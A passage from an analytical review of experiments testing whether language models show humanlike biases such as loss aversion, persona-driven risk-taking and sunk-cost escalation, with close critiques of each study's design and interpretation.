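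Whether the report described 43 people or 10,583 made no detectable difference, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying. With 43 people, a reported 60 percent is consistent with a population figure of about 45 to 75 percent, so a reader who uses the report as advice should trust it less than one based on the larger sample. This argument is weaker for the even bet, which 75 percent of the loss-averse group refused, because a sample of 43 would rarely produce that figure by chance if the population were evenly split.

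The currency experiments suggest that the reports should matter most where copying the reported behaviour gives up the least expected money. Refusing a bet costs, on average, half the difference between the gain and the loss, which is nothing for the even bet, 50 cents for the $5 loss and a dollar for the $4 loss. GPT-4o's answers should therefore have differed most between the two reports at the even bet, but they differed most at the $5 loss. Qwen showed the same tendency, but it was too small to be reliable.

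Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that GPT-4o was already slightly loss averse, so it was most undecided, and easiest to sway, at a loss just under $6. A habit of refusing even bets would have the same effect, because a report can do little to change the model's choice on a bet it refuses anyway. GPT-4o's average of 1.07 under the gain-seeking report means that about five sessions in six refused the even bet, assuming that all of them accepted the smaller losses and refused the $7 one. It also took the sure option every time Payne made it choose between options of equal value. In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered all six bets together, and the reports then affected only the even bet, where copying loses no money on average. The expected loss at which a model stops copying evidently depends on how the questions are presented.

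### Research papers in the prompt

In their last experiments, Yechiam and Tarabeih put the title and abstract of a real paper on loss aversion in the prompt, then offered the six bets and three more with losses of up to $10. The papers were all meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Brown and colleagues estimated an average λ of 1.96 from 150 studies, and Walasek and colleagues estimated 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and found 1.07 for bets with gains and losses of equal size.

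With no paper, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. It rose to 1.79 after the abstract that reported strong loss aversion and was 1.04 after the one that reported almost none. When the prompt contained the whole paper, the figures were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen moved much less, to 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. (Yechiam and Tarabeih did not give Qwen the full papers, because it handles such long texts poorly.)

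Which model imitated more therefore depended on the source. Qwen followed the fictitious crowd closely and the abstract hardly at all, while GPT-4o followed the abstract more than the crowd. The fictitious study listed what most people did with each bet, which a model can copy line by line, whereas an abstract gives an overall estimate that the model has to turn into choices. Whatever the reason, a single measure of how readily a model copies people would not have predicted both results.

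Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers on bias can become "self-fulfilling prophecies", since a model that reads about a bias then shows it. Their prompt weakens this conclusion because whenever it included a paper, it also told the model to answer using only the information provided. The no-paper condition lacked this instruction. A model that follows the instruction has little to go on except the human tendency described in the paper, so adopting that tendency may be the most reasonable way to comply. All three abstracts came with the instruction, so it cannot explain the differences among them, but it may have made those differences much larger.

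A test by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, avoids this problem because its prompt asked the model to answer rationally instead of copying people. The prompt began by asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected-utility theory. One version added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about prospect theory, this addition reduced rational answers by about 29 percent and raised humanlike answers by about 20 percent, compared with the opening instruction alone. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But adding a detailed four-step guide to calculating expected utility merely failed to help, which suggests that the content of the summary mattered too.

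### Copying from a prompt and learning in training

These experiments show that GPT-4o, Qwen and several other models are susceptible to reports of human behaviour, but not where the models' default behaviour came from. A report in the prompt changes the probabilities of the answers that follow only while it is present, whereas training changes the network's parameters and so affects every later conversation. A model could therefore follow such reports even if it did not acquire its default behaviour by imitating people.

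Without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, which is what an expected-value maximizer would score if it nearly always refused the even bet. Its training text almost certainly included decades of writing about loss aversion, much of it by researchers who reported a strong effect. If training on such papers had the same effect as putting one in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ should have been well above 1.09. The low score is evidence that the two are not equivalent, and it leaves hardly any default bias in this task for imitation to explain.

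A direct test would put the reports in the training data instead of the prompt. Researchers could train one copy of a network on documents about people who favour Tenits and another on documents about people who favour Tanas, then offer both copies the lottery with no report. Experiments that train a chosen risk attitude into a model come closer to this. Prompts can also supply a pattern less explicitly, such as through an example game, and one slot-machine study controlled for that influence.

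### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues looked for the source of bias by swapping the data used in finetuning, which follows pretraining and takes less compute to repeat. They began with two pretrained networks, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data. Each came with its own set of example instructions and answers. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They finetuned each network on each set separately, using three random seeds per combination to vary the order of the examples and some of the starting values.

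If the biases come from the instruction data, OLMo and T5 should have similar biases after training on Tulu-2. If they come from pretraining, the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases even though they trained on different instruction sets. Itzhak and colleagues scored every model on 32 biases, from −1 to 1, and used the scores as coordinates to measure the distance between models. On average, models built on different pretrained networks were 12 percent further apart than models that shared one. Models trained on different instruction sets were only 4 percent further apart than models that shared a set, and the difference for random groupings was 1 percent.

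The same pattern appears in a single bias, the certainty effect. With its original instruction data, T5 had the humanlike effect, at 0.17, and OLMo had the reverse, at −0.13. After the instruction data were swapped, most models built on T5 kept the positive score and most built on OLMo kept the negative one. Models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, which other developers had trained on two instruction sets, also grouped by pretrained network.

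This is the best available evidence that instruction data does not create these biases from nothing, but the effect is modest, since a 12 percent difference in distance leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used a cheaper training method and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their retrained models reproduced the original models' biases only roughly, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

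OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. To determine whether human behaviour in the text was responsible, researchers would need to pretrain two networks of identical design, one of them on text with the accounts of human bias removed. The swap does show some persistence, as the disposition view predicts, because a bias that keeps its direction after training on unfamiliar instructions passes a mild version of the retraining test.

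Both instruction sets consist of example answers, so swapping them does not test the effect of the later stage of training on human feedback. That stage produced the highest certainty-effect score in the group's 2023 study.

### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

Bini and colleagues suspect that this later stage makes models more humanlike. They gave 16 questions from the psychological literature to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking each question 100 times. Six questions concern preferences, such as which gamble to take. For these, the researchers count an answer as rational if it fits expected-utility theory. The other ten concern beliefs, such as how probable an event is, and mostly have a correct answer.

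Larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly humanlike answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly answered two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The rise in humanlike preferences was statistically significant between generations, but not between small and large models of the same generation.

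Bini and colleagues conjecture that advanced models rely more on human feedback, which makes their preferences more like people's, and that more data and computing power help them find the correct answer when there is one. They tested neither idea. Successive generations of models differ in training text and architecture as well as in feedback, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

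The preference answers were also uneven in ways the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of humanlike answers from the largest model in each family.

| Human pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing for gains, gamble for equivalent losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Overweighting small probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
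| Judging each gamble separately instead of the combined result | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Preferring known odds to unknown odds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More impatience about delays now than about the same delays later | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Kahneman and Tversky describe the first three patterns together, and the training data of all four models presumably discussed their work many times. Yet none of the models showed the human tendency to overweight small probabilities in any of 100 runs, and Llama 3 showed none of the three patterns. A model that reproduced all human behaviour would show all three. GPT-3, an older and much weaker model, did overweight small probabilities when Binz and Schulz tested it, which also fits badly with the idea that models' preferences grow steadily more humanlike.

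A narrower kind of imitation could explain the contrast between preferences and beliefs. Textbooks label the common answer to a probability puzzle as an error and give the correct one, but they usually describe people's choices between gambles without naming a correct choice. A model that had learned from both kinds of passage would answer probability puzzles correctly but choose between gambles as people do, even without training on human feedback. Bini and colleagues used questions closely based on published ones, so this kind of recall could have affected their results. As in some of the framing studies, arithmetic also cannot settle a choice between $500 and an even chance of $1,000, because the expected values are equal.

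The large models' beliefs were also sometimes irrational. Bini and colleagues showed three of them charts of a random series and asked for forecasts. The models' forecasts were close to the best possible one step ahead, but five steps ahead they made the human mistake of expecting recent values to persist for too long. When the prompt included the formula that generated the series, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased in the human direction, although people's forecasts do not change when they are given the formula.

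### Predicting what people choose

If a model copies people accurately, it should be able to predict what they will do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models to predict a participant's choice in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so the share who picked each gamble was known.

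When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule and matched GPT-4o's predictions only moderately, at 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule. In a check on 1,000 of the choices, models that reasoned gave the same answer on every run, whereas people facing the same pair of gambles often chose differently.

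Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' choices were less rational but hardly closer to people's. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in this condition, had a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices, compared with 0.64 with reasoning. Its answers were best described by a mixture of weighing the probabilities correctly and ignoring them. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions came closer to people's actual choices.

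The models were much better at predicting what people infer from a choice. Liu and colleagues used an experiment in which someone picks one bag of sweets over others and observers judge how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Observers make these judgements as if the chooser were rational, though people do not always choose rationally themselves. GPT-4o came closer to people's assumptions about one another than to their behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because editors remove mistakes and fallacies from much of the writing that models learn from.

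The imitation view depends on what exactly the models copy. Human writing includes gamblers' stories and reports of experiments, but also worked sums and advice on betting sensibly. A model that draws on all of it might calculate when a gamble looks like an exercise and answer like a person when it looks like a famous puzzle or a story. That would explain why Bini and colleagues found humanlike answers and Liu and colleagues found overly rational ones. It would also make the imitation view hard to refute, because nearly any answer resembles something that somebody has written. To make a prediction that could prove wrong, the view must specify in advance which kind of writing a model will imitate for a given prompt.

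Liu and colleagues used abstract gambles and models from 2024, and they did not ask people to make the same predictions. Earlier research has found that people also expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are, so human forecasters might have made a milder version of the models' error. Suitable training can close the gap between prediction and behaviour. After Binz and Schulz trained a language model directly on this collection of choices, it predicted them about as well as machine-learning models fitted to the same data.

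## Experiments that assign a persona

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular character, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader. Unlike the reports of human behaviour in Yechiam and Tarabeih's prompts, it usually doesn't state what the character would choose, so the model has to infer the choice from what its training text associates with such people. If the model's default behaviour persists across roles, it should shift every character's choices in the same direction, for example by making them all more cautious than the people they represent.

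### A slot machine and three characters

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor character. In each round, the model either chose an amount to bet or stopped, and a win paid back twice the bet. The chance of winning was 50 percent on one machine and 35 percent on another. On a third, it started at 40 percent and rose after each loss. The prompt did not reveal these odds. Each character played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds each on every machine.

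| Character | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average risk score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 63.4 |

A decision to stop counted as a round, so the rich character's average of 1.1 rounds means it usually left without betting. The published counts imply that it bet in only 16 of its 166 rounds, and that the poor character chose to stop about five times in 150 sessions. Nearly all the poor character's other sessions must have ended at the 50-round limit or when the money ran out.

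The risk score is the model's own estimate, given in every round. For the poor character, its correlation with the number of rounds played was 0.03, so experience with the machine made almost no difference. The middle-income character's score rose a little, mostly in the first five rounds. The model also rated each machine's fairness, giving the 50 percent machine an average of 60 out of 100 and the 35 percent machine 54, even though the 35 percent machine returns only 70 cents per dollar on average. At its usual bet of about $7, the poor character would lose an average of about $2 a round on that machine.

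Dubedy calls this belief rigidity. But the prompt didn't define the score, and a slot machine is risky whether or not the last few spins won. The contradictions between the reports are stronger evidence that they followed the role. In 302 rounds on the 35 percent machine, the poor character described its mood as "cautious" and its strategy as "risk-seeking".

### Separating the role from the instruction

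Dubedy interprets the differences in session length using prospect theory, placing the poor character on the loss side of the value curve, where people gamble. But the character hasn't lost anything when the session begins. Prospect theory predicts gambling here only if the character's reference point is above $50, and the experiment doesn't measure the reference point.

The goals explain the results more simply. A model following an instruction to avoid unnecessary risk has no reason to play a slot machine, while one following an instruction to take calculated risks has to play. Dubedy correctly points out that the prompt didn't say how long to play, but the goals alone would produce the same ranking of the three characters. The balances also differ by a factor of 200, which Dubedy lists as a limitation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the label "poor", the $50 or the goal kept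 the model playing.

Separating the effects of label, balance and goal would require testing every combination of the three. There are 27, including a rich character with $50 and an instruction to take risks. At 50 sessions each on one machine, the experiment would need 1,350 sessions, three times as many as Dubedy ran. If session length followed the goal whatever the label and balance, the experiment would have measured obedience to instructions. If a "poor" character played longer than a "rich" one when both had $500 and no goal, the label itself would affect the model's risk-taking. The design also needs a condition with no character and no goal, to show which characters changed the model's default behaviour.

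Other prompts raise the same problem. Some slot-machine experiments vary the goal without assigning a character. In an investment task, a role such as an embattled executive gives the model both an identity and pressure to carry on.

### Personality traits

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, gave their characters a personality but no financial goal. They used the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Each prompt listed adjectives for one trait, with qualifiers that set its strength from 1 to 9. For example, a character low in conscientiousness described itself as "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy".

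Hartley and colleagues then measured certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount an agent considers equally good. A 90 percent chance of $100 is worth $90 on average, so an agent whose certainty equivalent is $85 is slightly risk averse. From the answers to 56 gambles, they estimated loss aversion and separate prospect-theory exponents for gains and losses. All three parameters equal 1 for an agent that maximizes expected value.

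Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all scored close to 1. With personas, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet showed the links between personality and risk that psychologists find in people. Claude 3 Haiku and the two Gemini models showed patterns contrary to those links.

A preprint of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, which covers only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, found that openness affected GPT-4o's exponents more than any other trait did. Openness had a correlation of 0.63 with the exponent for gains and 0.44 with the exponent for losses, so more open characters were less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble to avoid losses, as studies of people also find. Extraversion had a weaker effect on the exponent for gains (0.28), and the other three traits had no reliable effect on either exponent. All five traits affected loss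 aversion, with agreeableness having a larger effect (−0.68) than openness (−0.55).

GPT-4 Turbo's risk-taking, by contrast, rose with openness within the low levels and within the high levels, but fell across the scale as a whole. The low levels use one set of adjectives, such as "socially conservative", and the high levels use their opposites. Hartley and colleagues suggest that the model handled the qualifiers within each set but did not treat the two sets as ends of one scale.

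These results, like the differences Payne found between models, do not fit the plain imitation view well, although weaker models may just be bad at playing a character.

Hartley and colleagues also report that the smaller versions of the advanced models showed no cognitive bias. They describe these versions as distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's output, and infer that distillation does not pass on everything the larger model has learned. This is plausible, since a large model's ordinary output would contain few characters with unusual personalities making bets. But Hartley and colleagues did not test it, and there are other explanations. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku gave less stable answers even without a persona, which makes any link with personality harder to detect. Claude 3 Haiku also did show a pattern, but it went against the human one.

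No personality in the preprint made GPT-4o risk seeking for gains or risk averse for losses. More openness only moved its choices closer to expected value. Characters low in openness came closest to the classic human pattern of avoiding risk for gains and seeking it for losses. In this task, the humanlike bias appeared in certain roles and was nearly absent by default. The limit on risk-seeking might come from the model's habit of calculating expected value, as the disposition view predicts. But it might also be accurate role-play, since most open-minded people don't accept unfavourable gambles either.

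### Simulated survey respondents

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared the lottery choices of 1,307 survey respondents in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing with those of models assigned their personas. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked each model to answer as that person.

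They measured risk aversion by fitting the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*), where *r* = 0 means maximizing expected value and a higher *r* means more risk aversion. One Sydney lottery offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which averages 10.25. Someone with the real respondents' average *r* of 0.42 would value it the same as a sure 7.3, while someone with the average *r* of GPT-4o's imitations of them, 1.39, would value it the same as a sure 1.7. The table gives the average *r* for each city.

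| City | Real people | GPT-4o, English prompt | GPT-4o, Chinese prompt | o1-mini, English prompt | o1-mini, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

With English prompts, the simulated respondents were more risk averse than the real ones in every case except o1-mini's simulation of Hong Kong. Chinese prompts moved the models further from the real respondents in all four comparisons, but only GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing changed much. If Chinese prompts led the models to imitate Chinese speakers, the models' answers should have moved closer to those of people in Nanjing and Hong Kong. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were trained mostly on English text and learned too little about how Chinese speakers make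 decisions.

The simulated risk attitudes also had a similar spread in every city, while the distribution of real respondents' attitudes varied more in shape. Song and colleagues conclude that the models apply a generic, "one-size-fits-all" attitude. This is consistent with the models having a default attitude that persists when they are assigned roles. GPT-4o ranked the four cities in the same order as the real data, from Nanjing (least cautious) to Hong Kong (most cautious), but the surveys didn't all use the same lotteries, so the order may reflect differences between the questions.

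### The attitude intended and the attitude shown

A model may identify the risk attitude a character should have and still not choose accordingly. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested this with 400 invented people and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The models first labelled each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Then, in character, they divided $10 between a share fund and government bonds. Finally, they accepted or refused a series of sure amounts in place of a gamble.

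| Measure | Llama 3, men | Llama 3, women | OLMo 2, men | OLMo 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Dollars put in shares | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| Exponent for gains | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The models distinguished sharply between men and women when labelling them, less when investing for them, and not at all when gambling for them. In the gambles, the two models differed from each other far more than the personas did. Llama 3 was risk seeking and weighed losses less than gains in every persona, while OLMo 2 stayed close to expected value. Each model's tendency persisted across personas, as the disposition view predicts.

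Liu, Yang and Tam instead interpret it as a sign that the models cannot handle complex economic decisions. Their method may also have hidden small differences. In their example gamble, worth $130 on average, the sure amounts near that value were about $15 apart, so a change in a character's switching point registered only if it was a whole step. The software also always chose the most likely answer, which hides small shifts in probability.

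More explicit characters did not at first produce the expected difference in risk-taking. Llama 3's exponent for gains was 1.208 for characters who loved risk, such as an entrepreneur who skydives and buys cryptocurrencies, and 1.220 for cautious ones, such as an accountant who avoids speculation. The risk lovers should have had the higher exponent. Liu, Yang and Tam then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of one answer relative to another. The preferred answer was a statement that suited the character, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" for a risk lover. Afterwards the exponents were almost equal, at 1.213 for the risk lovers and 1.212 for the cautious characters. Loss aversion changed more, falling from 0.42 to 0.16 for the risk lovers and rising from 0.32 to 0.55 for the cautious characters, but even the cautious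 characters weighed losses less than gains.

Personality prompts worked better in an earlier experiment by Borman and colleagues (2024), *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* The prompts changed risk appetite in the expected direction in a simulated investment task, and the models resembled people more in the simulation than in a survey. The simulated task is closer to the $10 investment, where Liu, Yang and Tam also found sensible differences, than to the list of sure amounts, so a persona's effect seems to depend on the task.

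The most careful comparison of intended and displayed attitudes concerns social preferences, or how much an agent cares about other people's outcomes. For *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts wrote 24 characters who gave different priorities to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. Three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played these characters in games where private gain conflicts with a shared good, such as conserving a common resource. The models also played with no assigned preferences, a default condition that Dubedy's design lacked.

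Abels and colleagues estimated each character's priorities from its moves, allowing for the possibility that it planned only one round ahead, repeated its last move or sometimes chose at random. An environmentalist character that contributes little may have ignored its instructions or failed to foresee the consequences. Without allowing for these possibilities, an experimenter would mistake poor planning for selfishness.

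The estimated priorities broadly matched the intended ones, though mismatches varied by model, game and priority. Preferences measured with standard questionnaire-style choices did not consistently predict how the models played, similar to the split between labels and gambles in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Evidence from these games applies to risk only by analogy, because their formula adds up payoffs without a term for risk attitude. If a character were cautious because it feared an uncertain loss, that caution would appear as something else.

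### A range of roles and a default

Some of these models took on very different attitudes to risk from one persona to the next. This range shows that a model can represent many attitudes, but it doesn't show whether the model has a default, just as an actor's roles as a miser and a gambler don't show how he handles his own money. Testing for a default requires prompts that assign no role. If the model has one, its choices should be consistent across wordings and tasks.

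A model can have a stable default disposition and still imitate an assigned character. Hartley and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who gave several models a personality questionnaire in 2,500 versions that varied the wording, language, format and order. The scores varied less than scores do among people, yet they shifted predictably when the prompt assigned a character. Contamination of the training data with questionnaire items makes this weaker evidence than choices would be, but the design measures a model's default scores separately from the range it can produce when assigned a character.

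The errors a model makes when playing personas can also provide evidence about its default. Suppose a model's default *r* is 0.5, and two characters should have an *r* of 0 and 1. If the model plays them at 0.2 and 0.8, its default has pulled both towards 0.5. If it plays them at 0 and 1, the role has replaced the default completely. This test needs a known target for each character, which the real respondents provide in Song and colleagues' study.

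Song and colleagues' simulated respondents were much more cautious than the real ones. A simple pull toward GPT-4o's default doesn't explain this, because Hartley and colleagues found the model close to risk neutral by default, which should have made the simulated respondents less cautious. Perhaps GPT-4o has a stereotype of survey respondents as timid. Alternatively, it may have no single default. Hartley and colleagues' prompt told it to think step by step, whereas Song and colleagues' prompt asked for answers without reasoning and drew attention to "potential risks". GPT-4o was also cautious in Payne's forced choices. Running the same lotteries with the same instructions but no character would separate these explanations, but Song and colleagues report no such control.

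### The default assistant as a persona

The comparison with an actor assumes there is someone behind the roles. Defenders of the character position, such as Marks and colleagues, can reply that the default persona, the Assistant, is also a role.

Lu and colleagues (2025) found that when a model plays different characters, its internal activity varies along a direction that reflects how much the character resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful, professional human types. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant end appears to make a model drift out of the Assistant character, and emotional conversations can have a similar effect. Post-training therefore seems to have selected the default character from those the network could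 already play.

If so, the Assistant's risk attitude might follow from the rest of its personality. Hartley and colleagues found that models without a persona generally describe themselves as more open, conscientious and agreeable than people do, and less neurotic. They suspect that the openness comes from human raters rewarding creative answers. This profile is compatible with nearly any risk attitude, because in people, openness and low neuroticism go with taking more risks for gains, while conscientiousness and agreeableness go with taking fewer. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes the effect of post-training on risk attitudes as underexplored.

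Some default habits also don't seem to belong to any character. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then corrected itself, apparently because of a strong bias towards "no" on simple arithmetic questions. They suggest that the network was portraying the Assistant badly. A tendency to pick the first option in a list could be a similar defect. It would persist across prompts, as the disposition view requires, without being part of any role.

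Post-training shapes a model to respond as the Assistant, so telling it to pretend to be a poor gambler may elicit the Assistant's idea of a poor gambler. A pretrained network continuing a gambler's diary would not have the Assistant in between. Comparing the two on the same bets would show how much of the model's default behavior persists in a role because of the Assistant. A more direct test would push a model's internal activity away from the Assistant while it chooses between gambles. Its usual caution would belong to the Assistant character if it disappeared, and to the network if it remained in every character.

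## Investment tasks with money already spent

Sunk-cost experiments usually ask the participant to act as a manager deciding whether to keep funding a project. Most derive from a single business-school exercise.

### Staw's two-stage experiment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. In the first stage, students read ten years of financial data and gave $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. They then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years. In the second stage, students divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Some students skipped the first stage and read that a predecessor had made the first investment.

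Students gave the most money to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. The usual explanation is that people want to justify their earlier decisions.

The company has already spent $10 million in every condition. Good and bad results give the divisions different prospects, so only the comparison between one's own earlier choice and a predecessor's holds prospects roughly constant. That comparison isolates personal responsibility. Someone who kept funding the division simply because $10 million had gone into it, whoever spent it, would behave the same way in both conditions, so the experiment would not detect the effect of the past spending.

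Replications of the human result have also been inconsistent. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition that should produce the most escalation and found none. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a mixed replication from 2022 and a failed one from 2021, in which 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. A model that imitates people could therefore copy either the textbook result or the different behavior of many actual participants.

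### The same task with o4-mini

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials in four studies with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Their first study repeats Staw's design with 500 trials per condition. The table shows how much of $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | After good results | After bad results |
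|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

After bad results, the model gave the division less money when the model itself had made the first choice, the reverse of Staw's finding. The gap was $0.53 million, under 3 percent of the budget. The division's results explained 89 percent of the variation in the amounts, and responsibility for the first choice explained 0.2 percent.

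Responsibility may not explain even the small gap. Only the prompts in which the model had made the first choice added that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. The model also picked its own division in that condition, whereas the predecessor's division was picked at random.

Barkett and colleagues call the pattern "rational divestment", but their prompt asked the model to base its allocation on each division's contribution to future earnings, which amounts to advice to ignore sunk costs. They also had no condition with an equally weak division that had received no earlier money. The model might have given such a division $4 million or $6 million, so the study cannot show whether the lost $10 million had any influence. The study does rule out, for this model and prompt, a large increase in funding caused by the model having made the first choice.

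This result is evidence against simple recall. The prompt kept Staw's divisions and sums and set the story in 1967 and 1972, which gave the model plenty of cues to reproduce the textbook result, yet it did the opposite. It behaved more like the 365 participants in the failed replication, but a reasoning model that calculates which division will earn more would do the same without copying anyone.

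### Advising and deliberating

In the second study, the model advised a financial vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to put more money into the same division or to move it to the other one. The model's support for the proposals makes an odd pattern:

| Results of the first investment | Proposal to reinvest | Proposal to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
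| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

Taken literally, o4-mini's answers mean that it favoured abandoning a recovering division and mostly opposed abandoning a failing one. This is hard to reconcile with the first study, where it gave a successful division more than $14 million of the $20 million.

The percentages may instead count how often the model recommended staying with the original division, since Barkett and colleagues label them support for escalation. The 85.8 percent would then make sense, because the model was urging the vice-president not to leave a recovering division, but the 5.6 percent would still be strange. On either reading, the model never backed a proposal to put more money into a failing division. Barkett and colleagues' overall escalation rate of 26 percent is not informative, because 492 of its 520 cases come from trials in which the vice-president wanted to switch.

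The third study had two agents exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. Escalation was the outcome in 46.2 percent of discussions when one agent was the vice-president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2 percent when the agents were peers who decided jointly.

The accompanying figures for the average share of money given to Consumer Products contain an error. The averages listed for the hierarchy (0.462) and for peers (0.992) are identical to the escalation rates. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall average of 0.728, but the listed overall average is 0.487. Someone probably entered the escalation rates in the wrong column, so the actual allocations in each group are unknown.

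If the escalation rates are correct, the structure of a conversation greatly changed the model's decisions, which should not happen if one disposition governs its choices across roles. But every discussion concerned a division that had bad results and had already received money. Without discussions about a division that had received none, the 99.2 percent escalation rate could reflect two agreeable agents endorsing whichever plan one of them proposed first.

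### An executive with a stake in the division

The fourth study replaced the two stages with a single prompt, which cast o4-mini as a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades while it declined and a rival division gained momentum. The character had stock options that depended on the failing division, and faced a divorce, a child's college fees, and threats to their job and reputation. Asked to divide $50 million between the two divisions, the model gave the failing one an average of 68.95 percent, or about $34.5 million. It gave that division at least 60 percent in 97.45 percent of the 2,000 trials.

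Barkett and colleagues compare this average with an even split, but a neutral model would not divide money evenly between a declining division and a rising one. Judging by the first study, a neutral share might be nearer a quarter, so the prompt's effect may be larger than they estimate. The number of trials makes the result look more precise than it is, because the two thousand runs of a single prompt mostly measured how often o4-mini gave each of two answers. The median share equals the lower quartile (64.61 percent), and the highest share equals the upper quartile (83.60 percent), so at least a quarter of the runs gave the first figure and at least another quarter gave the second, to two decimal places.

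The choice may reflect a conflict of interest rather than a sunk-cost error. Suppose the company gets back 90 cents for each dollar it puts into the weak division and $1.30 for each dollar it puts into the strong one. Moving $10 million to the weak division then costs the company $4 million. If the move also adds $200,000 to the value of the executive's options and protects the executive's salary, the executive comes out ahead, regardless of what was spent over the past twenty years.

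The prompt also described the character as a leader dealing with sunk costs, reputation management and long-term professional identity. A model that plays this part well will probably favour the division, just as GPT-4.1 kept gambling when Dubedy's prompt told it to take calculated risks. The result therefore fits the imitation view, but it is weak evidence of what o4-mini would do without a character to play.

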